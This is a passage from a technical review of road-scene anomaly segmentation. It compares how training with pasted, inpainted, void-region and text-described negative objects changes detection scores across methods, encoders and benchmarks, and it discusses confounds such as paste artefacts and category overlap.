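| RbA | Swin-B (labelled images) | Cityscapes | 300 COCO images | RoadObstacle21 | 87.8 → 91.8 | 3.3 → 0.5 |
| RbA | Swin-B | Cityscapes | 300 COCO images | RoadAnomaly21 | 86.1 → 90.9 | 15.9 → 11.6 |
| RbA | Swin-B | Cityscapes | 300 COCO images | RoadAnomaly | 78.5 → 85.4 | 11.8 → 6.9 |
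| RbA | Swin-B | Cityscapes | 300 COCO images | Fishyscapes L&F, validation | 61.0 → 70.8 | 10.6 → 6.3 |
| Softmax entropy | DINOv2 (unlabelled images) | Cityscapes | COCO | RoadObstacle21 | 42.7 → 81.5 | 4.3 → 1.0 |
| Softmax entropy | DINOv2 | Cityscapes | COCO | LostAndFound-NoKnown | 36.9 → 85.4 | 14.9 → 1.2 |
| MOoSe, entropy | convolutional | BDD100K | COCO | RoadAnomaly | 41.5 → 55.9 | 36.8 → 23.6 |
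| Density → UEM | Swin-B (labelled images) | Cityscapes | COCO | RoadAnomaly | 32.3 → 65.4 | 56.5 → 28.0 |
| Density → UEM | Swin-B | Cityscapes | COCO | Fishyscapes L&F, validation | 5.5 → 43.5 | 69.2 → 18.9 |
| Density → UEM | CLIP (images with text) | Cityscapes | COCO | RoadAnomaly | 50.7 → 87.8 | 34.7 → 10.8 |
| Density → UEM | CLIP | Cityscapes | COCO | Fishyscapes L&F, validation | 13.3 → 55.8 | 38.7 → 4.1 |
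| Density → UEM | DINOv2 (unlabelled images) | Cityscapes | COCO | RoadAnomaly | 64.8 → 92.9 | 28.3 → 9.0 |
| Density → UEM | DINOv2 | Cityscapes | COCO | Fishyscapes L&F, validation | 15.0 → 79.0 | 40.7 → 1.6 |

The two entropy rows come from an experiment by Shoeb and colleagues, and the UEM rows from Nayal and colleagues. MOoSe, a method from Galesso, Bravo and colleagues' *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adds several small output branches that each use a different amount of context. Its network was trained on BDD100K, a driving dataset separate from Cityscapes.

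Every row improves on both measures, with AP rising by 4 to 64 points. This is good evidence that training with negatives improves results on these test sets. It doesn't show why, because a network that has learned to recognise COCO's animals and one that has learned to ignore harmless changes in the road could both produce the same two scores. It also doesn't show that the gain extends to other objects. *Prior2Former* (Schmidt, 2025) argues that datasets cover only a fraction of the real world's diversity, however good the benchmark results are.

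The comparisons also don't fully isolate the effect of the negative objects. RbA's second version gets 2,000 extra training steps as well as the pasted objects. The paper varies the probability of pasting an object into an image from 0.05 to 0.4 but has no run at zero, which would show the effect of the extra steps alone. UEM adds a small trainable module to the network, so its rows reflect both the negatives and the module.

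Chance in the fine-tuning is a smaller worry, because RbA's AP on RoadAnomaly had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points over five runs. But RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, and the RbA team used it to choose the number of steps and the pasting probability. The gains of 4.0 and 4.8 points on the hidden test sets are therefore more reliable than the gain of 7.0 points on RoadAnomaly.

### The same negatives, used differently

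The RbA paper also reports results for several ways of training the same starting network with COCO negatives, some of which made it worse. Each cell in the test set columns gives AP, then FPR95. The last column gives mean intersection over union on Cityscapes, which measures how well the network segments the known classes.

| Training with negatives | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes L&F, validation | Known classes |
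|---|---|---|---|
| none, RbA score | 78.5 / 11.8 | 61.0 / 10.6 | 82.3 |
| RbA loss, last layers only | 85.4 / 6.9 | 70.8 / 6.3 | 82.2 |
| RbA loss, whole network | 76.0 / 9.5 | 73.9 / 6.0 | 80.8 |
| mean squared error, last layers only | 80.7 / 15.8 | 69.1 / 22.1 | – |
| PEBAL | 79.0 / 7.2 | 62.7 / 25.6 | 75.3 |
| DenseHybrid | 78.6 / 12.3 | 36.9 / 21.1 | 80.3 |

After DenseHybrid training, AP on the Fishyscapes images is 24 points lower than with the RbA score and no negatives. This may be weak evidence against DenseHybrid itself, because a rival team adapted it to a network it was not designed for. The mean squared error result is harder to dismiss because it uses the same score, network and negatives as the RbA row above it, and differs only in how the loss penalizes a pixel that misses its target. The RbA loss stops penalizing a negative pixel once its score is high enough, while mean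 squared error pulls the score towards a fixed value. With mean squared error, FPR95 on the Fishyscapes images doubles instead of falling.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most such losses perform about equally well on small images, but that doesn't seem to carry over to road scenes. Among the five losses the RbA paper compares, the gain in AP on RoadAnomaly ranges from 1.5 to 7.0 points.

The best all-round version of RbA changes only 0.21% of the network's weights, and UEM gains 28 points or more with its network frozen. So the encoder doesn't have to change for negatives to help. Its features already separate many unknown objects from the inliers, and the last layers learn to use that separation. Retraining all of RbA's network helps on the small lost cargo of Fishyscapes, but on RoadAnomaly it gives a lower AP than training without negatives.

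This also changes the likely explanation for PEBAL's failure on RoadObstacle21. RbA retrains an even smaller part of its network than PEBAL and does well there, so the main problem is probably the older features that PEBAL builds on. When Nayal and colleagues gave PEBAL a DINOv2 encoder, its AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 45.1% to 93.0%. Both versions train with negatives, so the gain of about 48 points came from the change of network. That is more than negatives added in all but two rows of the first table.

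Published results differ on how much fine-tuning with negative objects reduces performance on the known classes. The RbA paper reports practically no loss, while Shoeb and colleagues measured a drop of 2.5 points for RbA and 1.6 for maximized entropy. The encoder may explain the difference, since Nayal and colleagues found that fine-tuning with negatives does more damage when the encoder is DINOv2.

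### Whether a stronger network gains less

If better features already separate unknown objects from inliers, training on negative objects should improve results less. The RbA paper tests this with five encoders, listed here by their AP on RoadAnomaly before training on negatives. The shortfall is 100% minus that AP.

| Encoder | RoadAnomaly AP | Gain | Share of shortfall removed | Fishyscapes L&F AP | Gain | Share of shortfall removed |
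|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | 21.6 → 52.0 | 30.4 | 39% | 24.8 → 44.6 | 19.8 | 26% |
| ResNet-101 | 38.1 → 61.9 | 23.8 | 38% | 30.1 → 47.1 | 17.0 | 24% |
| MViT | 57.2 → 73.1 | 15.9 | 37% | 47.8 → 63.7 | 15.9 | 30% |
| MixT | 65.7 → 78.1 | 12.4 | 36% | 40.3 → 51.3 | 11.0 | 18% |
| Swin-B | 78.5 → 85.4 | 6.9 | 32% | 61.0 → 70.8 | 9.8 | 25% |

The gain from negatives on RoadAnomaly shrinks steadily, from 30 AP points to 7. But negatives close about a third of the gap to perfect AP with every encoder, and about a quarter on the Fishyscapes images. Much of the shrinkage therefore comes from having less room to improve, and a lead of only a few AP points near the top of a leaderboard doesn't show that negatives have stopped being useful.

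UEM shows no shrinkage at all. On RoadAnomaly, it removes 49% of the shortfall with Swin-B, 75% with CLIP and 80% with DINOv2. The corresponding figures on the Fishyscapes images are 40%, 49% and 75%. The encoder with the best density score to begin with also benefits most from the negatives, relative to what was left to gain. (Nayal and colleagues print an AP of 64.0% for the last of these in one table and 79.0% in three others. Since 64.0 is exactly the difference between 79.0 and the starting value of 15.0, they probably entered the gain in place of the score.)

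A network's accuracy on the known classes is a poor guide to how well it detects anomalies. CLIP has the lowest Cityscapes accuracy of the three networks, at 77.8% against 81.6% for Swin-B, but its AP on RoadAnomaly is 18 points higher than Swin-B's before training with negative objects and 22 points higher after.

Changing the encoder can raise AP more than adding negatives. In RbA's comparison on RoadAnomaly, MViT without negatives has a higher AP than WideResNet-38 with them, and MixT without negatives has a higher AP than ResNet-101 with them.

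### Which scores gain most

Training with negatives raises the AP of the DINOv2 network's softmax entropy by 48.5 points on LostAndFound-NoKnown, the largest gain in the first table apart from UEM's on Fishyscapes. Part of this gain is due to softmax entropy's poor performance before that training. The network's highest logit, which requires no extra computation, already reaches an AP of 60.2% there without negatives. Measured from that baseline, the gain is 25.2 points, about half as much.

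On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues report an AP of 42.73% for both the highest logit and the entropy. The FPR95 values are also almost the same, but the component F1 is 21.9% for one and 15.0% for the other, so one of the AP values may be a copying error. If both are correct, it is still unclear whether negatives help more on unfamiliar roads, because the answer depends on which score is the baseline. The gain over the highest logit is larger on RoadObstacle21 than on LostAndFound-NoKnown (38.8 against 25.2 points), as one would expect if negatives taught the network to ignore changes in the road. But the gain over entropy is smaller on RoadObstacle21 than on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

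MOoSe shows more directly how the score and the loss interact. Without negatives, the highest logit is its best anomaly score on RoadAnomaly, with an AP of 43.6% against 41.5% for entropy. After training with negatives, entropy leads by 55.9% to 53.2%. Galesso and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss, which explicitly rewards high entropy on negative pixels.

For mask-rejection scores, RbA's gains of 4 to 10 points are the only clean evidence. UNO can't be compared in the same way because its output class for negatives needs real or synthetic examples. *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation* (Grcic, 2023) reports that training with negatives further improves EAM, and scores from two different comparisons suggest that the improvement is large. On RoadAnomaly21, EAM's AP is 76.3% without negatives and 93.8% with them, and its FPR95 is 93.9% without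 them and 4.1% with them. The fall in FPR95 would be expected if negatives stopped the masks of known classes from absorbing strange objects. But Nayal and colleagues write that EAM was also trained on Vistas, and it is unclear whether both versions were.

A density method can use negative objects to train the network or to change the score. cDNP+OE keeps the same score as cDNP but trains the underlying network with negatives. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, its AP is about 8 points higher than plain cDNP's, a gain similar to RbA's. UEM keeps the features and changes the score, and its gains are far larger, at 28 to 64 points.

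However, UEM's GMMSeg density is a weak starting point. On the Fishyscapes validation images, it reaches an AP of 15.0% with frozen DINOv2, while the RbA paper reports 50.0% for GMMSeg with SegFormer, an earlier transformer network. SAFe without its SAM3 step, also without negatives, reaches 60.4% on the same images and 89.7% on RoadAnomaly. UEM's advantage over this version of SAFe would be 19 points on the Fishyscapes images and 3 on RoadAnomaly, though SAFe has newer encoders.

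Several methods of both kinds build on DINOv2, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives AP and then FPR95 from the survey by Shoeb and colleagues.

| Score on DINOv2 features | Negatives | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | no | 42.7 / 4.3 | 36.9 / 14.9 |
| Highest logit | no | 42.7 / 4.3 | 60.2 / 12.9 |
| PixOOD | no | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
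| Maximized entropy | yes | 81.5 / 1.0 | 85.4 / 1.2 |
| UEM | yes | 94.4 / 0.1 | 81.0 / 1.5 |

Replacing the highest logit with PixOOD, which uses no negative objects, raises AP on RoadObstacle21 by 46 points. Replacing softmax entropy with maximized entropy, which trains on negatives, raises it by 39 points. A better score on similar features can therefore provide most of the improvement that negatives bring to a simple score. The best method with negatives outperforms PixOOD by 5.5 points on RoadObstacle21 and by 0.3 on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

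FPR95 gives a different result on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where both methods trained with negatives flag about a third as many normal pixels as PixOOD, so they rank the hardest few percent of anomalous pixels better. All the methods use DINOv2 encoders, which removes the largest difference between entries on a leaderboard. These are still not strict same-network comparisons, because the encoders may differ in size and the methods process the features differently.

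### Hidden exposure

A method that uses no negative objects may still have been pretrained on images of the test categories, as with cDNP's ImageNet encoders. COCO and web image collections can cause the same hidden exposure.

The encoders in this section were pretrained differently. Swin-B and the convolutional networks are normally pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP was trained to match photographs with text, so its training data probably included images of most test objects paired with their names. DINOv2 was trained without labels on a very large and varied collection of images.

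A same-network comparison holds this exposure constant, so the exposure can't create the gain by itself, but it can still change the gain's size. If an encoder separates cows from cars well, training on negative objects has less to add, but the network can also learn from them more easily. The UEM results suggest that the second effect can outweigh the first.

Pretraining can also substitute for negatives, though not on every dataset. On RoadAnomaly, the density score on frozen DINOv2 has an AP of 64.8% without negatives, almost the same as UEM's 65.4% on frozen Swin-B with them. On the Fishyscapes images, where the objects are small pieces of cargo, the density score has an AP of 15.0%, against 43.5% for UEM. Nayal and colleagues attribute the advantage of DINOv2 and CLIP over Swin-B to their larger and more diverse pretraining data. That is plausible, but the three encoders also differ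 in design and training objective. Isolating the effect of seeing the test categories during pretraining would require pretraining the same encoder with and without them, which none of these comparisons does.

The newest methods rely even more on pretraining. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use no outlier data and train nothing. They prompt SAM 2, a general segmentation model, to segment the road using a few fixed points and a box, and flag areas that it doesn't confidently include in the road. A second pretrained model estimates depth, which helps discard flat things such as manhole covers. They credit the approach to what SAM 2 learned from large and diverse data, and acknowledge that both models are pretrained. Their method belongs in the "no outlier data" group by the benchmark's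 rules, but its success wouldn't show that a car could learn to find obstacles from ordinary street scenes alone.

Extra inlier data with more varied street scenes may help with domain shift, and negatives may too. If a team adds both at once, their effects can't be separated. According to the RbA paper, DenseHybrid's published results come from different models for each benchmark, fine-tuned on several datasets, including the varied driving-scene collections Vistas and WildDash.

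Separating the effect of negatives from that of extra street scenes would require testing one network with neither, with each alone, and with both. RbA comes closest, with three results on RoadObstacle21. Its AP is 87.8% with neither and 91.8% with negatives. If the 95.1% entry comes from a larger encoder and additional street scenes, those two changes together added 3.3 points, nearly as much as the 4.0 points from negatives.

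## Experiments that change the negative objects

Same-network comparisons show that negative objects usually help, but they don't show what a network learns from them. Several teams have studied this by keeping the training method fixed and changing the negatives. They varied how they inserted objects into the street scene, which categories the objects came from, and whether the objects were real. If networks mainly learn to detect paste artefacts, inserting the objects more carefully should change the results a great deal. The choice of categories should matter more if networks benefit mainly from category overlap.

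### Pasting familiar objects as a control

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, trained an anomaly detector separate from the segmentation network. The detector learned to distinguish street scenes from the photographs in ILSVRC, a part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and more than a million images. The first version labeled every pixel of a street scene an inlier and every pixel of an ILSVRC photograph an outlier.

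When all the street scenes came from Cityscapes, the detector learned a shortcut and flagged 93.8% of the pixels in Vistas, although Vistas also consists of ordinary street scenes. Bevandić and colleagues attribute this to Cityscapes having been recorded with a single camera, which makes its pictures easy to recognise as a group. With Vistas as the inlier data, the detector flagged only 0.01% of the pixels in Cityscapes but 99.99% of those in Pascal photographs without Cityscapes classes. Maximized entropy could have learned the same shortcut, but its good results on RoadObstacle21 suggest that it did so less, perhaps because its fine-tuning is short and the network must still classify every street scene.

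Even the version trained on Vistas did little better than random scoring at finding unfamiliar objects inside street scenes. Its AP was 13.1% on pasted animals that covered at least a tenth of the image. None of its training images contained a border between a street and an outlier.

Bevandić and colleagues therefore built a second version with pasted negatives. They took 544,546 ILSVRC photographs that have a box drawn around the main object. They trained on some of these photographs whole, and from the others they cut out the box, shrank it to 5% of a Vistas image and pasted it at a random place in that image. They also removed every Vistas training image with an animal on the ground. The table gives the AP of both versions on six test sets, along with the usual baseline, which flags pixels where the segmentation network's highest class probability is low.

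| Test images | Number | Highest class probability | Detector trained on whole images | Detector trained on pasted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal animals pasted into Vistas, at least 10% of the image | 369 | 28.8 | 13.1 | 87.9 |
| Pascal animals pasted without resizing, at least 1% | 31 | 9.9 | 2.4 | 78.6 |
| Real animals in Vistas photographs, at least 0.7% | 8 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 25.6 |
| Cityscapes objects pasted into other Cityscapes images | 288 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
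| Vistas objects pasted into Cityscapes images | 1,543 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 34.1 |
| Vistas objects pasted elsewhere in the same image | 1,873 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 19.7 |

The last three sets are controls that contain no unfamiliar objects, so a detector that responds only to novelty should score close to random on them. Training on pasted boxes raised AP on all three, for example from 3.6% to 19.7% on objects moved within their own image. Camera differences can't explain the gain on moved objects, though the objects' odd positions may have contributed. Bevandić and colleagues conclude that part of the success on pasted animals comes from recognising the pasting. The detector had trained on rectangular boxes that included some background, and the controls use objects cut out along their outlines, so what it learned about pasted edges seems to carry over to objects cut out differently.

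The results on real animals also suggest that the detector relies partly on pasting artefacts. Its AP falls from 78.6% on the small pasted animals to 25.6% on real ones, although the minimum sizes are similar and ILSVRC contains many animals in both cases. The baseline's AP also falls, but only from 9.9% to 6.1%. The detector's AP on real animals is still about four times the baseline's, so it learned more than how to spot cut-outs. Eight real photographs are too few to determine what share of the score on pasted animals came from artefacts.

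### Fishyscapes Static against Lost and Found

Fishyscapes offers a similar contrast on larger test sets, because its Static set contains pasted anomalies and its Lost and Found set contains real ones. In the next table, the first five rows come from Blum and colleagues and the last four from the comparison by Song and Lee.

| Method | Outliers in training | Static AP | Lost and Found AP | Static FPR95 | Lost and Found FPR95 |
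|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | none | 12.9 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | none | 44.0 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Embedding density, minimum | none | 62.1 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 47.2 |
| Void classifier | Cityscapes void regions | 45.0 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | Cityscapes void regions | 31.3 | 34.3 | 84.6 | 47.4 |
| SynBoost | Cityscapes void regions | 72.6 | 43.2 | 18.8 | 15.8 |
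| DenseHybrid | pasted objects | 80.2 | 47.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| PEBAL | pasted objects | 92.4 | 44.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | pasted objects | 95.2 | 46.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The three methods trained on pasted objects lose about half their AP on the real photographs. The AP of embedding density, which was not trained on pasted objects, falls by a factor of 14, and that of the highest class probability falls by a factor of 7. The smaller drop in the three methods is therefore not proof that they learned paste artefacts. Dirichlet DeepLab, which trains a network to output lower certainty on void regions, is the only method in the table with a higher AP on the real photographs.

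Much of the drop occurs because anomalies are rarer in Lost and Found, where they make up 0.3% of the scored pixels, compared with 2.5% in Static. A detector that catches 80% of the anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones on both sets would have a precision of 67% on Static and 19% on Lost and Found. Blum and colleagues also point to the very small objects in Lost and Found and to its housing areas, industrial areas and car parks, which look different from the streets in Cityscapes.

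FPR95, which doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are, rises from 0.8% to 4.4% for Mask2Anomaly and from 1.7% to 7.6% for PEBAL. These rises would fit a reliance on artefacts, but FPR95 also rises by 30 points for embedding density and falls for DenseHybrid. Small objects alone could produce such rises. Comparing the two sets therefore can't isolate the effect of artefacts, because too much else changes between them.

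### Making the inserted objects look real

A cleaner test changes the artefacts in the training images and measures the effect on real photographs. In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) did this with COCO objects. Before pasting each object, they passed it through an image generator, trained only on Cityscapes, that can redraw one picture in the style of another. The object kept its shape and content but took on the look of a Cityscapes image. They then fine-tuned only the last layer of a DeepLabv3+ network.

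The next table compares ordinary and style-aligned pasting on Fishyscapes Lost and Found for five scores computed from the fine-tuned networks' outputs. The last score is a pixel's highest class logit minus its lowest.

| Score | AP, ordinary | AP, aligned | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Entropy | 47.1 | 63.5 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
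| Highest logit | 51.8 | 67.4 | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| Free energy | 52.3 | 69.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| Highest minus lowest logit | 45.0 | 66.3 | 9.1 | 5.7 |

AP rises by 16 to 21 points without any change in the categories. For comparison, RbA gained 10 points on the same benchmark's validation images when negatives were added to training that had none. The rise in AP supports Zhang and colleagues' view that a network trained on ordinary cut-outs partly learns the difference in style between COCO and Cityscapes. Learning this difference does not help on a real photograph, where the same camera captured both the obstacle and the road. Paste artefacts in the training data therefore probably reduce outlier exposure's lead on real test images.

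The gain may be smaller on other datasets, since Lost and Found looks like Cityscapes, which the generator imitates. On RoadAnomaly, whose photographs come from the web, the full method with free energy has an AP of 46.4%, barely above PEBAL's 45.1%, and an FPR95 of 38.1%, compared with PEBAL's 44.6%. The paper doesn't include a RoadAnomaly run without style alignment. Zhang and colleagues think domain shift is the main obstacle on this dataset. For example, on a stony road the network would have to flag a rock but ignore the small stones around it.

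### Pasted, inpainted and street objects

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that varies both how objects are inserted and which categories they belong to. Its pipeline, POC, generates new objects inside existing street scenes. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts first finds the road. The program picks a random region on it and gives a square crop to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a prompt such as "A good photo of a cat". The generator fills in the region to fit the surroundings (inpainting). The segmentation model then outlines the new object, and the program discards the image if the model can't find one. The program then blends the object into the original photograph with a soft edge, which can preserve shadows and reflections.

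De Jorge and colleagues applied three existing methods, Mask2Anomaly, RPL and RbA, with the default settings of their original code. They compared each method before fine-tuning with three fine-tuned versions:

- one with COCO objects, cut out and pasted in the usual way;
- one with inpainted objects of the same COCO categories;
- one with inpainted objects from a list of 25 things that might turn up on a street.

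Each cell in the next table gives AP, then FPR95. The pipeline also produced the last three test sets, by inpainting the 25 street objects into scenes from Cityscapes, IDD (Indian roads) and ACDC (bad weather and night).

| Test set | Method | No negatives | Pasted COCO | Inpainted COCO | 25 street objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Mask2Anomaly | 36.8 / 13.9 | 64.5 / 13.1 | 73.0 / 9.2 | 68.8 / 11.4 |
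| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RPL | 1.6 / 66.3 | 58.4 / 3.2 | 69.2 / 1.6 | 74.2 / 2.7 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RbA | 61.0 / 10.6 | 70.9 / 8.7 | 78.9 / 3.3 | 76.7 / 5.4 |
| Fishyscapes Static | RPL | 13.9 / 38.5 | 89.6 / 1.2 | 95.1 / 0.5 | 94.4 / 0.7 |
| Fishyscapes Static | RbA | 59.2 / 17.7 | 72.2 / 4.0 | 77.6 / 3.3 | 77.2 / 3.4 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | RPL | 53.0 / 39.6 | 78.3 / 18.1 | 68.0 / 46.8 | 78.2 / 26.9 |
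| RoadAnomaly21 | RbA | 86.9 / 86.4 | 91.1 / 5.4 | 89.4 / 5.0 | 90.5 / 4.4 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Mask2Anomaly | 73.6 / 6.9 | 94.8 / 0.4 | 96.0 / 0.1 | 95.3 / 0.3 |
| RoadObstacle21 | RPL | 45.2 / 3.2 | 94.3 / 0.3 | 92.3 / 0.9 | 93.6 / 0.9 |
| RoadObstacle21 | RbA | 95.9 / 0.2 | 98.2 / 0.04 | 98.4 / 0.04 | 98.4 / 0.04 |
| RoadAnomaly | Mask2Anomaly | 55.7 / 52.2 | 78.9 / 18.5 | 78.0 / 24.6 | 82.3 / 36.7 |
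| RoadAnomaly | RPL | 15.0 / 70.4 | 59.2 / 27.1 | 64.2 / 21.4 | 69.4 / 21.7 |
| Generated, Cityscapes | Mask2Anomaly | 35.4 / 13.1 | 93.9 / 0.5 | 94.7 / 0.4 | 95.8 / 0.4 |
| Generated, Cityscapes | RPL | 13.8 / 44.9 | 88.4 / 0.7 | 94.3 / 0.4 | 93.2 / 0.5 |
| Generated, IDD | Mask2Anomaly | 42.9 / 12.0 | 85.5 / 1.0 | 89.1 / 1.3 | 87.7 / 1.1 |
| Generated, IDD | RPL | 3.5 / 61.4 | 78.7 / 1.8 | 90.0 / 0.7 | 85.8 / 1.0 |
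| Generated, ACDC | Mask2Anomaly | 10.3 / 26.7 | 72.8 / 6.2 | 72.0 / 8.4 | 74.5 / 7.6 |
| Generated, ACDC | RPL | 1.3 / 79.0 | 65.4 / 2.6 | 81.2 / 1.3 | 85.7 / 0.8 |

The scores on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 probably come from the small public validation sets. RbA without negatives reaches 95.9% on RoadObstacle21 here, but 87.8% on the hidden test images. Differences of a point or two on these sets therefore mean little.

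Pasted and inpainted COCO objects come from the same categories, so comparing them shows the effect of realism. On Lost and Found, inpainting raises AP by 8 to 11 points over pasting for all three methods, consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary pasting already provided most of the total improvement for Mask2Anomaly and RPL, and just over half of it for RbA. The inpainted objects differ in position as well as style, since the pipeline puts nearly all of them on the road. In a small study by de Jorge and colleagues, people preferred an image with this guided placement 43% of the time and one with random placement 18% of the time, with no clear preference in the rest.

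On RoadAnomaly21, inpainting realistic objects instead of pasting cut-outs lowers AP by 10 points for RPL and 2 for RbA. For Mask2Anomaly, AP drops from 94.7% to 92.1%, below the 93.0% it had before any fine-tuning, and FPR95 is also worse than without negatives (8.4% against 3.9%). De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the strong domain shift limits the benefit of realistic objects. Cut-outs from thousands of different cameras may also prepare a network better for web photographs than objects that all match Cityscapes.

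Two results are evidence against the idea that networks trained on cut-outs mainly detect cut edges. If they did, they should do better on Static, where the test objects are also cut-outs, than networks trained on inpainted objects. But RPL and RbA both do about 5 points better with inpainted objects, and Mask2Anomaly's pixel-level F1 at the best threshold is nearly the same either way (82.7% pasted, 82.0% inpainted). Training on pasted COCO objects also raises Mask2Anomaly's AP from 35.4% to 93.9% on the Cityscapes version of the generated test sets, which contain no cut-outs from other photographs.

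Inpainting leaves traces of its own, so a network might still learn to detect generated pixels. To guard against this, de Jorge and colleagues also inpainted people, cars and other known objects into the test sets, where flagging them counts as a false alarm. They don't report a separate score for these objects, but a detector of generated pixels could hardly reach an AP of 94% on test sets that contain them.

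### What the categories contribute

De Jorge and colleagues read the good results of the 25 street objects as a sign that these methods are "somewhat robust" to the choice of categories. But the list is closer to COCO than that reading suggests, since ten of its entries have a direct counterpart there: suitcase, skateboard, chair, sofa, cat, dog, bird, horse, sheep and bear. The other fifteen include a stroller, garbage bags, a wheelie bin, a mattress, a cement mixer, a skunk, a crocodile, a llama and a tiger. Twelve of the 25 are animals, so about half the inserted objects should be animals if the program draws the names evenly. If it drew evenly from the COCO categories outside Cityscapes, about one in seven would be.

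On the sets with many animals, the street list does better than inpainted COCO. RPL gains 10 points of AP on RoadAnomaly21 and 5 on RoadAnomaly, Mask2Anomaly gains 4 on RoadAnomaly, and RbA gains 1 on RoadAnomaly21. On Lost and Found, which has cargo instead of animals, two of the three methods do worse with the street list. Category overlap would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the lists differ in many other ways, and Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly is 12 points worse with the street list even though its AP is better.

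The generated test sets are a stricter test of whether category overlap matters, because their anomalies come from the same 25 categories as the street list. Across the two methods and three sets in the table, training on the street list beats training on inpainted COCO three times and loses three times, and its average advantage is 0.2 points of AP. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that COCO's greater variety makes up for its missing categories. A network that has seen cats and bears may also have little trouble with a tiger. Exact overlap therefore seems to matter little here, but the experiment doesn't test how a network would do on objects unlike any in its training list.

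None of the experiments described here removes the animals from COCO, which would be the most direct test of overlap. The closest, the street list, adds animals instead.

Without negative objects, RbA has a respectable AP on RoadAnomaly21 but an FPR95 of 86.4%, as one would expect if the masks of known classes absorb some anomalies. Any of the three kinds of negative lowers the FPR95 to about 5%, so learning to reject unfamiliar objects in this way evidently doesn't require a particular list of objects or a particular way of inserting them.

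The same 25 object types appear in all three generated sets, so the sets also show how the scene affects detection. When trained with pasted COCO negatives, Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 93.9% on Cityscapes scenes, 85.5% on IDD and 72.8% on ACDC. De Jorge and colleagues found that anomalous pixels score high on every dataset, while the scores of normal pixels rise as the scenes become less familiar. In one night image, Mask2Anomaly gave the dark sky a high anomaly score. Training with negatives reduces such false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. It lowers FPR95 most on the ACDC scenes, by 20 points for Mask2Anomaly and 76 for RPL, but the gain in AP does not grow steadily as the scenes become less familiar.

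How much a network learns about real objects from generated ones can depend on the network. De Jorge and colleagues added six kinds of inpainted animal to Cityscapes as ordinary classes, then tested the trained networks on real Pascal photographs. Segmenter, a transformer, reached a mean intersection over union of 92.4%, close to the 94.8% it reached when trained on real Pascal images. DeepLabv3+, an older convolutional network, reached 30.4%, against 80.6% when trained on real images. It also did much worse than Segmenter on Pascal's cars, people and other known classes when both were trained on plain Cityscapes, so its poor result with the generated animals is at least partly due to the network itself.

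### Outliers described in words

Song and Lee try to widen the range of negatives with language. They draw 10,000 random words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and convert them into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. They keep candidates from the 5% least similar to the known classes and sort them into 50 groups by distance. The network learns a text prompt for each group and uses these prompts to search for unfamiliar objects. In half of the training steps, they also add random noise to the network's internal representation of the pasted object, so that the same cut-out can represent a wider range of things.

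Their ablation starts from an AP of 92.2% with the basic vision-language network. Adding the word groups raises it to 99.0%, and adding noise raises it to 99.3%. The number of groups hardly matters, since one group gives 98.95% and fifty give 99.03% with a slightly worse FPR95. The benefit of text-driven outliers may therefore come from having a learned prompt for unknown objects at all, rather than from the variety of words.

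The ablation scores match the paper's results on Fishyscapes Static, so the test objects were almost certainly cut-outs from twelve categories that also exist in COCO. Song and Lee still paste COCO objects during training, so a borrowed category list should help most on this test. The complete method has an FPR95 of 15.0% on Lost and Found, compared with 1.1% on Static. Training with the words but without the COCO objects would show whether language can replace those objects.

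### Negatives that need no borrowed list

The leftover (void) regions of Cityscapes can serve as negatives instead of objects from another collection. They come from the same camera and are already part of the scene, so they have no paste artefacts. They also have no category list that matches the tests.

*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) compared maximized entropy, which uses COCO, with methods that use void regions. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

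| Method | Negatives | LostAndFound-NoKnown | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void classifier | void regions | 4.8 / 47.0 | 10.4 / 41.5 |
| SynBoost | void regions | 81.7 / 4.6 | 71.3 / 3.2 |
| Maximized entropy | COCO | 77.9 / 9.7 | 76.0 / 1.3 |

From the first and third rows, they conclude that COCO is a better stand-in for unknown objects than the void regions. SynBoost complicates this conclusion because it also learns from void regions, yet it beats maximized entropy on LostAndFound-NoKnown and comes within 5 points of AP on RoadObstacle21. (The benchmark's own table lists maximized entropy at 85.1% on RoadObstacle21, which would make the gap 14 points.) Void regions can evidently be useful negatives for a method that, like SynBoost, combines them with other evidence.

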